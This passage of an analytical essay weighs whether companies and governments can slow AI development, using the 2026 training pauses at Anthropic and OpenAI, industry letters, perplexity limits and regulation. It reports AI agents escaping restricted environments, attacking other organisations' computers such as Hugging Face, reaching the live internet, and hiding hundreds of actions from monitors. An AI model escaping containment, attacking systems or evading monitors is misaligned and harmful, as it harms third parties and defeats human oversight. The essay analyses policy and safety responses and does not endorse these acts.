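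Another criticism is that the tax could slow economic growth by discouraging investment. Without it, Ana might have a smaller share of a much richer economy and still be better off than today. This is persuasive only if she has some claim on that economy, through savings, public benefits or a government that still answers to voters. The whole argument also assumes that property rights would survive. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right about gradual disempowerment, even Ben's legal title might give him little control over the machines.

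Anthropic's listing shows both how the gains from AI are concentrated and how they could be spread. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and at around $1.5 trillion 14 months later, when the public could first buy shares, so most of the increase went to people and companies that already had access. Their gain per share was less than eightfold because Anthropic had issued many new shares in the meantime. Since the listing, anyone with a brokerage account can own part of the company, and a government could buy shares for every citizen. That would spread the income from AI much more widely, but the founders' special share would still give them 50.1 per cent of the votes.

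## Whether firms or governments can slow the loop

In 2026 several companies tried to slow their part of the loop between technology and capital. People can now use those attempts to test the autonomy claim, which is that nobody can steer or stop the loop.

The claim gains support if companies or governments try to slow AI development and then give up, or lose their place to rivals who never tried. It loses support if a company or government holds development back for a long time, at a real sacrifice, and progress across the industry slows as a result. Pausing work that a company had no plans to do involves no sacrifice, so it would not count against the claim. A pause by one laboratory would also be weak evidence on its own, because its customers may move to a competitor while the industry continues at the same pace.

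### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The autonomy claim predicts this change, since a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is hard to keep in a close race.

But Anthropic also held back a new model, Claude Mythos, from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is otherwise scornful of Anthropic. Because Anthropic still delayed a release despite withdrawing its promise of restraint, the broken pledge is weaker evidence for Land's view than it seems.

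Most of the later pauses came after AI agents escaped the restricted environments where companies trained or tested them and, in some cases, attacked other organisations' computers.

| Start | What the company held back | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Release in June |
| August | OpenAI: part of its reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
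| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 released on 22 September |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | GPT-6.2 on sale by the end of November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

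Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model practises tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for OpenAI's August pause: its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work.

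The September pause had a clearer purpose, which was to improve security. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these, cut off internet access and resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the agents had moved between systems and reached the live internet. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that an earlier review had uncovered a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the safeguards on its products, but neither group has checked the repairs.

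These episodes refute the strongest version of the claim that the loop is autonomous, in which the people in charge only appear to have control. OpenAI stopped its most valuable training and restarted it when it chose.

The pauses are much weaker evidence against the claim that nobody can slow the industry. Every pause that has ended lasted no more than about four months, and the two companies kept releasing new models. Construction continued, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta hardly changed their spending plans. OpenAI's measure of pretraining progress also improved much faster in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That measure cannot show how much the pauses slowed progress, though, because the August pause affected reinforcement learning and the September one lasted only 11 days.

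### Calls to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, about 1,300 employees of the leading Western laboratories, including chief scientists of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark prints the full text in *Import AI 467*. The signatories write that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build those tools so that a slowdown becomes possible, but they do not ask for a slowdown itself.

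People who build frontier models have said that no single company can safely hold back, which strongly supports Land's argument. But they think the obstacle is a lack of equipment and agreements, which people can supply. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, calls it a collective action problem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that laboratories must improve their models more slowly because AI was speeding up its own development and safety work could not keep up. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

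He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that laboratories in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

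Both leading laboratories returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei announced the six-week delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

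Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people and require proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more", Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

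In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 does as well as if it were guessing between two equally likely options each time. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when the logarithm is between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to stop at an agreed value until they can monitor such models.

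A perplexity limit has an advantage over a cap on compute, because a laboratory with better algorithms could stay under the cap and still advance quickly. A METR employee makes this point in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But perplexities are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text and divides it into the same pieces, and later training can make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. The larger obstacle is getting firms to agree. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit would all have to accept the same measurements and restrictions.

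### What a pause costs

The median model stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks. A two-week pause uses up a little over a quarter of that lead, so a company can absorb it, perhaps without outsiders noticing. A six-week pause uses up most of the lead. A six-month pause is longer than the roughly four months that separate the best private models from the best open-weight ones, so a laboratory that paused alone for that long might find its customers downloading a better open-weight model for free.

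At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a laboratory that made no progress would fall about half a point behind in two weeks, 1.6 points in six weeks and 7 points in six months. If AI research has doubled in speed, those losses double too, so a pause sets a laboratory further back at the same time as the case for pausing becomes more urgent.

Amodei calls his six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei's estimate of the Chinese lag is longer than the four-month gap on common tests, perhaps because those tests understate the difference. If he is right, American laboratories have more time to spare than the public scores suggest.

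A delay also costs money. If a new model would add $20 billion a year to a laboratory's revenue, releasing it six weeks late would lose the laboratory about $2.3 billion in sales. But Anthropic has been turning customers away for lack of compute, so it can use some of the idle chips to serve them. Smaller experiments also continue during the delay and will recover part of the lost time, as Amodei admits in a note reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The delay therefore probably sets progress back by well under six weeks.

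Outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that nobody else saw the original November date, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Some evidence suggests that the delay was a real sacrifice. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month, and a company that lies in a prospectus risks being sued. It has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 people to follow, according to UA.News. That move is harder to explain as publicity, because those engineers would otherwise have been improving the next model.

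If all the American laboratories paused together for six weeks, none of them would lose its place, and they would give up only six weeks of progress. They could pause until competitors who had not agreed to stop caught up. That may take longer than the four months followers now need to match an existing model, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would probably slow down too if they had nothing new to imitate.

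### Whether a few companies find restraint easier

If each laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, whatever the others do, five laboratories will all keep it 59 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all keep it about once in 38,000 attempts. Having few laboratories therefore makes an agreement much more likely to hold, and it helps more if each laboratory can see what the others are doing and knows that they can see what it is doing.

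Frontier AI development relies on a few suppliers and on data centres too large to hide, which makes a pause in training easier to verify. But an outside observer can tell only that the computers in a data centre are running, not whether they are training a model or answering customers, so inspectors have to be inside the company to verify a pause.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.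 In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has not fully kept its own promise either, since it has intellectual property to protect. Evaluators can report that a company is training a model it said it would not, but they cannot stop the training.

Amodei thinks one company's restraint can spread without inspectors. Laboratories compete for the same researchers, and when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This works because there are few enough employers that each notices when it loses a candidate. Mowshowitz objects that recruits may praise whatever they think their new employer wants to hear, and that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race for capability. Amodei concedes part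 of this, saying a leading company has more influence on safety practices but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The same companies have strong reasons to keep going. Another of StanislavKrym's readers shows how even a company that sincerely fears disaster can have such reasons. Suppose its leaders believe that AI will turn out well 80 per cent of the time if they build it first and 60 per cent of the time if a rival does. By their estimate, stopping alone would double the chance of a bad outcome, from 20 to 40 per cent. The reasoning is sound if the estimates are, but the leaders of every laboratory can make the same flattering estimate of themselves, in which case none of them would stop.

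Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although shareholders who had paid for growth might have been expected to sell. Tech Trenches explains that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, investors did not panic, and Anthropic's founders could have ignored them if they had, because the founders control half the votes. Concentrated power inside a company can protect a pause from market pressure, but it would equally protect a decision to race.

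Competition law is a less obvious barrier to a coordinated slowdown. Rivals who agree to produce less usually break the law, because the shortage raises prices for customers, and an agreement to train weaker models could look similar. Critics of the slowdown already call it a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. So although the companies are few enough to reach an agreement, they need a state's permission to do so.

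### What governments can enforce

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is the broadest American measure but legally the weakest, because no court can enforce the companies' promises of internal controls and independent assessments. The Accord has still had some effect. OpenAI says that its agreements with the four evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Trump rejects any general slowdown and vowed in September never to "stifle" AI.

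The European Union has more legal power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, order its developer to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, remove the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion. A laboratory might still accept a fine that large if it thought the alternative was losing the race. The Act also works mainly by controlling access to European customers, so it has far less power over the unreleased models that drive the fastest part of the loop, such as those a laboratory in California keeps for its own research.

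The American government can enforce export controls by refusing licences to ship advanced chips to China and prosecuting anyone who ships them anyway. The controls slow Chinese laboratories but not American ones. Amodei wants to combine them with domestic rules, because a longer lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose. But American companies could use the longer lead to go faster instead. Export controls also give China another reason to build its own chips, and they intensify the rivalry between states that Land thinks capital depends on.

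The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The hotline does not allow either government to compel the other to act, but it could make a later agreement possible, because governments are unlikely to inspect each other's data centres before they have exchanged information about accidents.

In November the state of California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A court can order a company to pay and to change its conduct, so the case may restrain OpenAI more than the Accord does. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and usually takes years.

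Amodei now says voluntary measures are not enough and wants Congress to pass a law. Under his proposal, regulators could block a company from releasing, training or even internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A laboratory would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

A waiting period lengthens each round of the loop without changing its gain. Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation of models every four months and its internal loop has a gain of 1.1. Its rate of progress then doubles in about 29 months. If the laboratory waited 14 days in every round and did nothing else in that time, doubling would take about 32 months. With a 90-day wait, it would take about 51 months. A loop with a gain above 1 would still accelerate, but more slowly. To bring the gain below 1,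 a government would have to permanently require humans to do some of the research or forbid models above a certain level.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026). Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for restrictions are growing. Legislation is the most powerful way to slow AI development in the United States, but any such law would need either the signature of Trump, who has promised not to slow it, or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress.

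### Land's likely reply

A follower of Land could accept every fact in this record, because Land treats human resistance as negative feedback and allows for moments of correction in a process that runs away overall. The follower could say that OpenAI's 11-day pause served the acceleration, since the company repaired its defences and went back to training with more secure equipment. Even the six-week delay has an end date, and Amodei says a real stop is infeasible.

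This describes what happened in 2026 well, but it is a poor argument for the autonomy claim unless its defenders say how long "temporary" may last. If a ten-year pause would also count as temporary, no possible record could disprove the claim. Land offers a better standard. He counts China's centuries of restraint as real control rather than a long pause, and denies only that rivals can restrain the process while they remain rivals.

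That version could turn out to be wrong, because rivals have restrained themselves before. In 1963, at the height of the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they kept the agreement. Followers of Land could reply that the three countries continued testing underground, and that bombs earn no profits to reinvest. Both points are fair, and they suggest that rivals can give up one dangerous activity more easily than they can stop competing, and that AI would be harder to restrain than bomb tests because so many people make money from it.

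For AI, evidence against Land would have to include a company or group pausing for longer than its lead, while it had the money and chips to continue and a rival gained from its absence. If several competitors held back in this way and capability across the industry grew more slowly for a year or two, Land's followers would have no good explanation left. Nothing in 2026 came close, although Anthropic's delay meets part of the description, because the company had the money to continue and no rival promised to match the delay.

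Amodei says he will extend the delay if the security work is not good enough by January. If Anthropic waits longer while OpenAI releases a better model, that will be stronger evidence against the autonomy claim than all the earlier pauses. If pretraining begins on schedule, that will be consistent with what both Amodei and Land's followers expect.
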